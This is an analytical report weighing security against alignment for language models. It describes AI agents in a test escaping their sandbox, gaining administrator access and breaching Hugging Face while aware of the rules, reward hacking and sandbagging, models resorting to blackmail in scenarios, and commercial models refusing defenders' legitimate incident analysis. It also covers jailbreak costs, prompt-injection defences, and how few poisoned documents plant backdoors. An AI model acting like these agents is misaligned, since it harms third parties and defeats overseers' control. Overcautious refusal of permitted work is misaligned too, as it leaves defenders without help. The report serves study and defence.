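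The warning matters because a model can withstand prepared attacks and still fail against a person who learns from each attempt. Timm and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 with 1,500 prepared attacks and found no universal jailbreak, but AISI's experts found one for its hacking safeguards. OpenAI may have changed the safeguards between the two tests, so the comparison isn't exact.

The $14,000 is a lower limit only for FAR.AI's random search. If an expert charges $200 an hour, a jailbreak that takes seven hours costs $1,400. Timm and colleagues also assume that the attacker already has their software, so the figures are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

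### What the price has to exceed

An attacker who expects to gain $500 from a jailbreak will not knowingly spend $14,000 on it, but a criminal group that expects to gain $1 million will, and a government may not care about the price. NIST quotes Vassilev as wanting to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. That aim is practical against fraud and nuisance attacks, but hard to apply to an attacker with very large resources and a single catastrophic purpose.

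Reusing a jailbreak lowers its cost per request. If someone pays $14,000 for a universal jailbreak and uses it for 10,000 requests, each request costs $1.40. If they publish it, the next attacker pays nothing. The developer can respond by detecting and blocking the jailbreak quickly, so the speed of repair matters as well as the initial price.

An attacker who wants instructions for a weapon can also use whichever sufficiently capable model is cheapest to break, so the public's protection depends on a cost closer to $58 than to $14,000. But a thief who wants the emails in a particular company's assistant has to defeat that assistant. The company therefore benefits from choosing a model that is harder to break, even if weaker ones remain available elsewhere.

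Attackers can also try repeatedly, so a refusal rate alone doesn't show how much work an attack takes. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in its own set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If ten different attempts each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. However, the attempts may not be independent, and ten suspicious requests may get the account suspended.

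The price of a jailbreak also doesn't reflect the value of what the attacker gets. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of a framework for measuring the severity of jailbreaks that defeat safeguards against hacking, according to Business Standard's *Explained*. A developer needs to measure both price and severity, because a cheap jailbreak that produces rude poems matters less than an expensive one that produces working malware.

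### The cost to ordinary users

A defence can make attacks harder and still not be worth adopting if it makes the product much worse. Research on image classifiers gave reason to worry about this. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2018) used adversarial training to protect a classifier of small photographs. The training raised the classifier's accuracy on photographs that an attacker had slightly altered from under 4% to about 50%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered photographs from 95.2% to 87.3%.

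On these figures, the robust classifier is about 46 percentage points more accurate on attacks and about 8 points less accurate on other inputs. If all mistakes are equally bad, it is the better choice only when attacks make up more than about one input in seven. Raff and colleagues' formula would put the threshold lower, at about one in 12, because it assumes that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on ordinary inputs, whereas this one got half of the attacks wrong.

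Making a language model more resistant to attack often makes it refuse harmless requests. Nasr and colleagues found that filters could not catch many of their attacks without blocking many more legitimate inputs, because the attacks looked like ordinary office messages.

Filters for a narrow range of dangerous subjects have done better. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used written rules to generate training examples for filters on the model's inputs and outputs. The success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of real users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the system took 23.7% more computing power. The 2026 follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a refusal rate of 0.05% on real traffic.

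For a service with 10 million requests a day, refusing an extra 0.38% means 38,000 refusals, while 0.05% means 5,000. The trade-off has become much smaller for this kind of defence. One likely reason is that the filters cover a few dangerous subjects, while an adversarially trained image classifier has to resist attacks on every picture.

A filter with a low average refusal rate can also refuse one group of users far more often than others. If 1% of requests are about microbiology and all the refusals fall on them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% means that the filter refuses 5% of microbiology requests. Microbiologists may find the product barely usable for some work while everyone else notices nothing.

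### A guarantee outside the model

Prompt injection allows a different approach, because the deployer can often separate the user's request from text written by a third party. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system built around this separation. Five of the ten researchers also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, so they knew how easily filters fail.

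Suppose a user asks an assistant to find the plumber's latest invoice in the inbox and pay it. An ordinary assistant reads the email and then decides what to do next, but CaMeL chooses the steps first:

1. One language model sees the user's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program: find the latest email from the plumber, extract the amount and account number, and make the payment.
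2. Conventional software runs the program. The email cannot add a step, because the model that chose the steps never reads it.
3. When the program needs information from the email, a second language model reads the text and fills in the amount and account number. This model has no tools, so it can't send or pay anything.
4. The software labels each piece of information with its source and with who may see it. These labels stay attached as the program combines or copies the information.
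5. Before each action, the software compares the labels with security rules. For example, a rule could require the user's approval for a payment to an account number that came from an email.

The labels are necessary because fixing the steps in advance is not enough. A thief could put a different account number in the invoice without changing the program, and the assistant would then make the payment the user asked for, but to the wrong person. With a suitable rule, the software stops and asks before paying.

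Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which an AI agent uses email, banking and other tools while some of the material it reads contains hostile instructions. In the revised version of the paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for a system without protection. Some of this loss is hard to avoid. If a user says "do whatever the tasks in this email require", for example, nobody can write the full program before reading the email.

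This guarantee avoids the difficulties with filters because the software doesn't have to recognise a malicious sentence. However persuasive the email is, its text cannot reach the model that chooses the steps. NIST quotes Vassilev as saying that some prompt can potentially defeat any defensive infrastructure around an AI system. That claim is too broad if it covers designs like this one, in which the software enforces a specific limit on what hostile text can do.

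The limit does not cover several kinds of harm. An email can still cause the second model to give a false summary, and the user may act on it. A badly written rule can allow a harmful payment, and a user who approves every request will also approve the thief's. Information may leak indirectly, for instance if an outsider can see how many times the program fetches a web page. The conventional software can also contain bugs.

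CaMeL also treats the user and the model that writes the program as trusted. It doesn't stop a user from jailbreaking the assistant, and it doesn't correct the program if the model misunderstands an honest request. If someone had planted a backdoor in that model, the program could be harmful from the start. So this design makes one part of worst-case security achievable with moderate trade-offs, but leaves average-case alignment and the integrity of the model to other work.

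### A test that could settle the dispute

For most uses, putting security before alignment requires only evidence that developers can make an attack take more resources than the relevant attackers would spend, without ruining the product. It doesn't require proof that a model will resist every future attack, which no experiment can provide.

A convincing test would give independent experts strong AI tools, full knowledge of a model's defences and a large amount of time fixed in advance, perhaps several thousand hours. The testers would publish how long each successful jailbreak took, the refusal rate for ordinary users and what the developer spent. They would repeat the test after every major update for several years.

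If the time needed to break a model rose from hours to months and stayed there while attackers' tools improved, robustness would be a realistic goal against most criminals. If each new defence again fell within a few days, prioritising robustness would mean waiting for something that security spending could not achieve. The 40-fold improvement that AISI measured supports the first outcome, but it compares only two models, and the automated attack of February 2026 shows that the effort needed to break a model can also fall suddenly.

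For harms where one successful attack would be a catastrophe, even a defence that takes several months to break may not be enough. A guarantee enforced from outside the model would settle the question if it covered the harm and still let the system do useful work. CaMeL comes close to this for some unauthorised actions by an email assistant. Nobody has an equivalent for a chatbot that can explain how to make a weapon and must give that information only to the right users, because the harm is in the answer itself.

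## Whether behavioural tests can be trusted without a trusted supply chain

Error rates and jailbreak prices come from tests, and a test result helps a buyer only if it holds for the model the buyer uses. The evidence claim puts proof of integrity before trust in test results. Integrity here means that the buyer receives the same model the testers examined, and that the model has no behaviour that stays hidden during tests. Ordinary cryptography can easily show the first, but nobody can yet reliably show the second.

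### From data to plug-ins

Someone could have tampered with the hospital's appointment chatbot at any stage, from the collection of training data to the addition of the calendar plug-in. Google's *Secure AI Development Primer* covers the risks at most of these stages. The last column of the table shows what the hospital would notice if it tested only the chatbot's answers.

| Stage | Who could tamper | What the tests would show |
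|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Anyone who can edit a web page that the developer later downloads | Nothing, if the planted text teaches a response to a rare trigger |
| Cleaning and labelling data | An employee or contractor who labels examples | Worse answers if many labels are wrong, but probably nothing if a few are |
| Training code | Someone who gets malicious code into a machine learning library | Usually nothing, because the code can steal passwords without changing any answers |
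| Base weights | The original developer's staff, or anyone who modifies and republishes the model | Poor general performance, but not a backdoor |
| Fine-tuning and feedback | A contractor who writes examples, or users who give bad answers high ratings | Broad changes in behaviour, if the tests go beyond the new task |
| Storage and download | Anyone with a stolen password for the server that holds the model | Nothing, if the swap happens after the tests |
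| Plug-ins, memory and settings | A plug-in's publisher, or anyone whose text the system saves | Nothing, if the hospital tests the model on its own |

Behavioural tests are good at catching clumsy tampering. If a resentful labeller marks thousands of answers wrongly, the chatbot gets worse at its job and somebody complains. A careful attacker leaves ordinary answers alone, so tests of ordinary behaviour can miss the tampering.

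The supply chain also keeps changing after the tests. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, count the documents a system looks up during use as part of its supply chain. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, argues that testing a model in a chat window cannot certify the same model inside an agent with different tools and memory.

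Many organisations could not fill in the middle column for their own systems. In a survey for *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), a study by the company Plexal and the Oxford research centre GCSCC, 78% of participants reported limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. Only 18 people took part, so the figure is rough. There is a lot to keep track of, with more than 2.5 million public models on Hugging Face alone, according to *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a 2026 guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI.

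### What 10,000 clean tests establish

Suppose the hospital runs 10,000 independent tests and sees no failure. If each test fails with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* tests pass is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,   which gives   p ≈ 3 / n
```

Statisticians call this limit the *rule of three*. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. For 10,000 tests the limit is about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow 3,000 failures a day on a service with 10 million daily requests.

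The tests have to be independent. If the hospital made its 10,000 tests by rewording 100 questions, they may be worth little more than 100 tests, for which the limit is 3%. The limit also applies only to inputs like those tested.

A backdoor shows why this second condition matters. Suppose an attacker's trigger is an odd sequence of words that appears in one ordinary request in a trillion. The chance that any of the 10,000 tests contains it is about one in 100 million, and the hospital would need some three trillion tests for a 95% chance of including it at least once. The limit is still correct, because the chatbot fails on fewer than 3 in 10,000 ordinary requests, but the attacker knows the trigger and can make it fail every time.

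Matsuoka lists triggers other than phrases: dates, languages, the name of an organisation, a particular tool, and events spread over several turns of a conversation. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning the model was the trigger. A buyer could test such a model thoroughly, find nothing, and then activate the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on the buyer's own data.

Many backdoors respond to more than the exact trigger, which gives testers an advantage. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger often works, and in some models a single fragment is enough. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses. However, an attacker may be able to remove this imprecision by training the model to ignore near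 matches to the trigger.

### How many documents an attacker needs

The danger also depends on how hard it is to plant a backdoor. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (fragments of text, often parts of words), the attacker would need about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each, and more for larger models.

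In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones were generally trained on more text, as they would be by a commercial developer. The researchers gave each training set 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger and normally otherwise.

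The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Larger models were therefore about as easy to attack, but the documents were much harder for the developer to find.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack required. The model kept its general abilities and still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger, including those with a similar-looking phrase. It would therefore have passed a behavioural test run without the trigger.

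*SilentCall* (2026) extended the result to agents that secretly use a tool when a trigger appears, while giving the user the usual reply. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. But when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the backdoor also activated without its trigger, so an ordinary test may reveal it.

These experiments are some way from an attack on a frontier model. The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, compared with 671 billion for the open model DeepSeek-V3.1. A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is also of little use to most criminals. The researchers did not show that a backdoor planted at the start survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and further training on clean text gradually weakened one of their backdoors.

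*Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, found that fine-tuning on a few poisoned examples is not enough to plant a reliable backdoor in a modern, heavily trained model. It also found that a short period of further training restored most or all of the performance the model had lost on normal tasks, so a buyer can't rely on lower scores to reveal a backdoor. Together the two studies suggest that an outsider could produce enough poisoned text to create a backdoor but might not be able to make it last. A contractor who controls the fine-tuning has a much better chance.

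### Backdoors that outlast safety training

A developer who suspects a backdoor might try to train it away. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested this on models they had deliberately given backdoors. The models behaved well until they saw a cue, such as a particular year in the prompt, and then did something harmful, such as writing insecure code. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training. In some cases adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more exactly, so they looked safer in tests but kept the backdoor.

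Hubinger and colleagues controlled the training themselves, so their experiment shows that a backdoor can last, but not that an outsider could plant one. It also doesn't show that backdoors are impossible to remove. Matsuoka cites later work that removed backdoors more successfully, without knowledge of the trigger, through adversarial training on a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing a prompt).

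Those activations can also reveal problems that don't show in the model's answers. Matsuoka reports that simple classifiers reading them could detect when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. Given one normal case and one in which the model was about to misbehave, the classifiers ranked the two correctly more than 99% of the time. This would help a company that monitors a model in use, but the warning comes only once the trigger has appeared.

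Microsoft's scanner, released in February 2026, looks for the trigger in advance. It works in three steps:

1. It prompts the model with formatting markers from its chat template, which can cause a poisoned model to repeat parts of its training data. Poisoned examples tend to come out more often than clean ones, and some contain the trigger.
2. It picks out pieces of text that recur in this output.
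3. It tries each piece as a trigger and scores the effect. A real trigger tends to dominate the model's attention whatever else the prompt contains, and it makes the response unusually predictable.

Matsuoka reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed response, and flagged none of 13 clean models. In the earlier example, the buyer still put the chance of a backdoor at 2.4% after ordinary testing. A clean result from a scanner with these results would cut that to about 0.3%, if the backdoor was a kind the scanner can find.

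The test included only 13 clean models, though, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. Even at 1%, a scan of all of Hugging Face would wrongly flag about 25,000 models. The scanner needs the model's weights, and Microsoft tested it only on models with at most 14 billion parameters. It also works less well on backdoors whose output varies, such as insecure code, and these may matter most.

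Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tried the first step on one of their own backdoored models and found only weak evidence that it had memorised the poisoned examples. Their own method doesn't require the model to leak those examples. They train a second model, which they assume is clean, to copy the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The tester then gives both models a wider range of prompts and looks for those where the two models' activations differ most.

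One test model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. The method ranked 518 groups of prompts by how suspicious they looked. On a scale where 1 is a perfect top ten and a random order scores about 0.01, it scored 0.74 for this model and 0.34 for a reconstructed sleeper agent. The team also trained models to evade the method, but could not do so without weakening the backdoor.

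This is promising because the tester doesn't have to guess what is wrong. But the method only identifies a suspicious subject, so a person still has to find the trigger. The researchers also included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. Most of the models had about 7 billion parameters. A buyer also may not have a second model known to be clean.

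Detecting a trigger is also easier than controlling what it does. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters with known triggers, and used the models' internal features to separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the response.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can change a model much more widely than the people doing it expect. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws that the prompts had not asked for. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes how the resulting models gave malicious advice and acted deceptively on subjects unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code did not do this, nor did models trained on insecure code that the prompts presented as teaching material. Researchers call the effect *emergent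 misalignment*.

The size of the effect depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20% on eight questions that Betley and colleagues picked afterwards for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models. Only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed it in both training runs, and three more showed it in one. The misbehaviour appeared late, after the model had learned most of the coding task. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping training early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the coding skill.

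*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) nevertheless calls the effect robust across model families and sizes. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) lists studies that reproduced it with other data, including bad medical advice. The choice of data may explain much of the disagreement, since Schreiber and Goldstein cite work in which medical and security data had a stronger effect than code.

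As an attack, this has obvious weaknesses. *Innocuous-Seeming Data* mentions an objection by Minder and colleagues that training only on narrow data is unrealistic, because real training would mix in ordinary examples. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that 200 benign examples were enough to undo the damage from insecure code.

This problem appears without a trigger, so ordinary tests can also find it. If 6% of answers to broad questions are misaligned, asking 50 of these questions has about a 95% chance of producing at least one misaligned answer. But a contractor who checks only whether the model's code runs would never ask them. To catch this kind of fault, the hospital needs wider tests more than a perfect record of the model's origin.

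### Signatures and ingredient lists

A digital signature lets the hospital check that nobody has changed a model since its developer released it:

1. The developer puts each file of the finished model through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short number, or hash. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and with a modern function nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one.
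2. The developer lists the file names and hashes in a document called a manifest.
3. The developer combines the manifest with a private key, a secret number that nobody else has. The result is the signature.
4. The developer publishes the model, the manifest, the signature and a public key that matches the private one.
5. The hospital uses the public key to check the signature against the manifest. If they match, someone with the private key signed this exact list.
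6. The hospital computes the hashes of the files it downloaded and compares them with the list. Any difference means that a file has changed.

If the testers publish the hashes of the model they examined, the hospital can also confirm that it has the same one. Google suggests that organisations go further and record their test results in a signed statement. This establishes the first half of the evidence claim with very little effort.

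A signature check works only if the hospital has a genuine copy of the public key and nobody has stolen the private key, since a thief could use it to sign anything. A hospital that uses a model over the internet never receives the files, so it has to trust the provider about which model is answering. Matsuoka also points out that a matching hash for the model does not rule out a poisoned memory or a malicious plug-in.

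A signature covers the finished product but not what went into it. To record that, developers can write an *AI bill of materials*, which extends the component lists many software makers already produce. Sheh and Geappen describe two standard formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, which now have fields for a model's training datasets, provenance, licences and integrity information such as hashes. A British project called TAIBOM aims to cover the whole chain, from training data to the system's results. Model cards, which many developers publish, instead mainly describe how well a model performs and what it is for.

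The list is most useful after something has gone wrong. Sheh and Geappen compare it to the batch numbers on food, which let a manufacturer recall only the contaminated batch. If somebody discovers that a dataset contained poisoned pages, every hospital with a complete list can check whether its chatbot depends on that dataset.

But a bill of materials can list only what the supplier knows and chooses to disclose. An entry for a dataset of 260 billion tokens wouldn't reveal 250 bad documents in it. So although a bill of materials makes a known backdoor easier to trace, it does little to show that a model has none.

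### What attackers have done so far

In July 2025 an attacker got hold of an access token with excessive permissions for Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. Matsuoka recounts that the attacker used it to insert an instruction telling the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon's build process automatically included the instruction in an official release, but a syntax error kept the code from running. Amazon withdrew the token and published a clean version.

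A signature on that release would not have helped, since Amazon itself published it. Tests of the underlying model would not have helped either, because nobody had changed the model. An assistant without permission to delete files in bulk would have protected the hospital better.

In May 2026, malware called Mini Shai-Hulud compromised about 323 packages on npm, a public registry of reusable JavaScript code. It stole passwords and other credentials, and it added itself to the startup settings of AI coding agents so that it would run again in the next session. Replacing the model and clearing the chat history would not have removed the malware.

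Neither attack involved a backdoor in a model's weights. Matsuoka reviewed the public evidence up to August 2026 and found no confirmed case in a released model. This is only mildly reassuring, because such backdoors are hard to find and few people are looking. But it fits Lai and Spring's view that attackers take the easier route, which at present is ordinary malicious code. An organisation with little money should probably check its code, passwords and plug-ins before it pays anyone to scan weights for hidden triggers.

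### Faults that nobody planted

Advocates of alignment first can reply that a signature guarantees only an exact copy of a model, even a badly trained one, and that honest developers can also produce hidden faults. *Persona Features* describes a model that became broadly misaligned after reinforcement learning with an automatic grader that rewarded bad advice. In another experiment, models that learned to exploit loopholes in the scoring of real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though not broadly misaligned. A developer whose grading software contained a mistake could cause similar damage without noticing.

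Some of these faults may appear only under particular conditions, as a backdoor does. Matsuoka cites Anthropic's tests of models from several companies in invented corporate scenarios. The models sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked information when that seemed the only way to reach their goal, but almost never did when the scenario contained no such conflict. For a tester, such a conflict is in effect a trigger that nobody planted, so no bill of materials would list it and the developer may not know about it.

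The reply is right that integrity is not enough. It also shows that integrity doesn't always have to come first. If a chatbot gets drug doses wrong in tests, the hospital has reason to reject it whether or not anyone tampered with it.

But the reply does not show that behavioural tests can be trusted. If honest training can produce conditional faults, clean results may be misleading even when every supplier is trustworthy. Both sides therefore need a way to find behaviour that appears only under conditions the tester hasn't thought of. Haselhorst and colleagues' method doesn't depend on how the behaviour got there, so they applied it to planted backdoors and to models that underperform on purpose or may censor political topics.

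A blind trial would show whether such methods are good enough to trust. One team would fine-tune hundreds of copies of several large models. Some copies would have hidden behaviour triggered by phrases, dates, tools or events spread over a conversation, some would have faults from badly designed but honest training, and the rest would be clean. The team would know how the detection methods worked and try to evade them. A second team would get the weights and have to identify which copies were which. If it missed none of 300 faulty copies and raised few false alarms, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1% on its miss rate for faults of those kinds.

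With a method that reliable, a buyer could test a model of unknown origin and believe the result, and the evidence claim would be much weaker. If detection kept failing, buyers would have to rely on provenance to make planted backdoors less likely, and on limits outside the model wherever a single hidden trigger could do serious harm. Researchers could also help by placing a few hundred poisoned pages in a realistic web dataset, putting a large model through a commercial developer's full training process, and reporting whether the backdoor remained.

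## What recent failures show

Laboratory studies of poisoning and jailbreaks show what could go wrong. Real failures are fewer and messier, but nobody staged them to demonstrate a weakness. To relate a failure to the dispute over whether security or alignment should come first, it helps to ask whether an attacker was present, whether a limit outside the model would have stopped the failure, and whether better behaviour by the model would have.

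| Failure | Attacker present? | Would an outside limit have stopped it? | Would better behaviour have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases a flattering version of GPT-4o (April 2025) | No | No, though a slower release would have reached fewer people | Yes |
| A coding agent deletes a live database (July 2025) | No | Yes | Yes |
| An intruder adds a destructive instruction to Amazon Q (July 2025) | Yes | Yes | Possibly, if the assistant had refused to carry it out |
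| Anthropic's models break into three organisations during tests (disclosed July 2026) | No | Yes | Probably |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (July 2026) | No person intended it | Yes, but only a stronger limit than OpenAI had | Yes, if it had held in nearly every agent |
| Commercial models refuse to help Hugging Face investigate (July 2026) | Yes, from the investigators' point of view | No, because the safeguards were the problem | Only if the model had known who was asking |

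These are examples, not a representative sample, so the number of rows without an attacker does not show how common accidents are. Where the last two answers are both yes, either kind of work alone could have been enough.

### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each task gives an AI agent a program with a particular flaw, which the agent has to use to obtain a secret string of text called the "flag". To find out the most the models could do, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. The agents worked in a *sandbox*, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, but they could fetch software packages from a server inside OpenAI.

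OpenAI's technical report traces the incident back to May, when an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May some agents had used a flaw in the server to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed around that time.

On 26 June agents gave themselves administrator access to the server. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use put the server out of action. OpenAI then took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes it knew about. OpenAI resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

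Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

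The agents got in by combining credentials that users had left exposed online with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI, they ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to concern hacking tests. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI connected it to the agents four days later.

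Wijk and colleagues think that most of the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI would mark their work, whereas OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to cheat with. The agents had already worked out how to calculate the flags, but after reading the paper that describes ExploitGym, they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped to find clues about this scorer at Hugging Face. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

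### The security reading

Many security practitioners saw ordinary negligence. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the attacker's moves were familiar and only its speed and autonomy were new. It recommends old remedies, such as isolating anything that runs code, giving each machine account only the access it needs, and replacing credentials often.

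OpenAI's own report gives plenty of support to this view. Many of the research workloads shared a single credential for the package server. In early July, the people in charge of incident response didn't know that the agents were messaging one another, or why it mattered. On 19 July, agents broke into more of OpenAI's own systems using an operating-system flaw that was already public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The breach began more than six weeks after the company first noticed forbidden internet access.

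This reading explains why the agents could do damage and why they had so long to do it. It is less convincing when it treats the fix as basic. OpenAI had a boundary, and the agents crossed it by finding previously unknown flaws. When OpenAI closed some routes in early July, the agents found others within two days. A team that fixes flaws one at a time will struggle against thousands of agents searching for more.

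A stricter version of the security argument still holds despite this objection. OpenAI could have copied the necessary packages into the sandbox beforehand and given the agents no connection to a server that could reach the internet. After the incident, it did remove the package server from that environment. However, in their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that 30-year-old security methods will be enough for more capable agents.

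The security reading also doesn't explain why the agents tried to leave the sandbox, since an accounting program running in a sandbox with the same flaws would not have tried.

### The alignment reading

People who study alignment point to what the agents wrote while they worked. Language models of this kind write out reasoning before they act, and Wijk and colleagues read some of it with the help of other AI models. Many agents acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One did so and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These transcripts are hard to reconcile with an early article by Fortune (2026), which suggested that the AI didn't know it was hacking.

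Ethical concerns occasionally changed what agents did. One agent refused to take part. Another avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but went on using stolen credentials. A third asked the group whether it should email the owner of a private dataset from an account it had broken into, and a fourth vetoed the idea as social engineering. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack joined in. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human about other agents' misconduct, and none did.

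These findings are somewhat uncertain. The investigators checked whether agents understood that they were breaking the rules in only 10 to 30 transcripts. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the material, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They caught the model making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. The quotations are still good evidence that at least some agents recognised the limit and ignored it.

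OpenAI's report suggests that the habit came from training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a hidden piece of software by testing how it responded. The agent found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, so training strengthened the behaviour. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model most responsible for the breach. The developer was minimising a loss that didn't measure what it wanted.

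Impossible tasks then gave the agents a reason to use what they had learned. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

Average behaviour would have been a poor guide to this danger. Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If the number was 20,000, the 700 attackers were only 3.5% of them. But nearly all the agents that were on the board when the attack began to spread joined it. A hopeless task and a crowd of cooperating peers together worked much like the unplanted triggers described in the previous section. A test that gave each agent a solvable task and no peers would probably have missed the danger.

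The alignment reading leaves out the unusual conditions. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work in groups, and did not intend to release. The other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, so the problem was not confined to the prototype. OpenAI says that the tendency to attack outside systems can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with the software and standing instructions of its commercial products. That result is preliminary, and the outside investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards. A reduction that large would be impressive, but 1% of 700 agents is still seven, and one agent's discovery was enough to equip the rest.

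The agents' attitude does not explain why people let the test continue after the alarm of 27 June, either. Each reading explains something the other cannot. Either remedy might have prevented the breach, but better behaviour would have had to hold in almost every agent, whereas a sandbox with no route out would have contained them all, whatever they intended.

### Safeguards that stopped the defenders

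Hugging Face had a second problem in July, when it investigated the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff tried to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first sent the material to leading commercial models, but the companies' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on Hugging Face's own computers. Hugging Face says that AI analysis finished in hours what would usually take days.

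Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that Hugging Face could detect the intrusion only because of the Chinese model. But Hugging Face says that an automated system that used language models had already flagged the breach, and that the refusals affected the investigation that followed.

A better filter might not have solved this. A defender and an attacker can submit exactly the same text, one to understand an attack and the other to repeat it. The harm then depends on who is asking, which the text does not show, so a model that refuses every attacker who sends that text must also refuse every defender who sends it.

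The companies also had reasons to be strict. In June, according to Fortune (2026), the Trump administration used export controls to block distribution of two Anthropic models after reports that someone had got past one model's safeguards against hacking. A company in that position faces serious consequences for helping one attacker and, until July, had faced few for turning away a defender.

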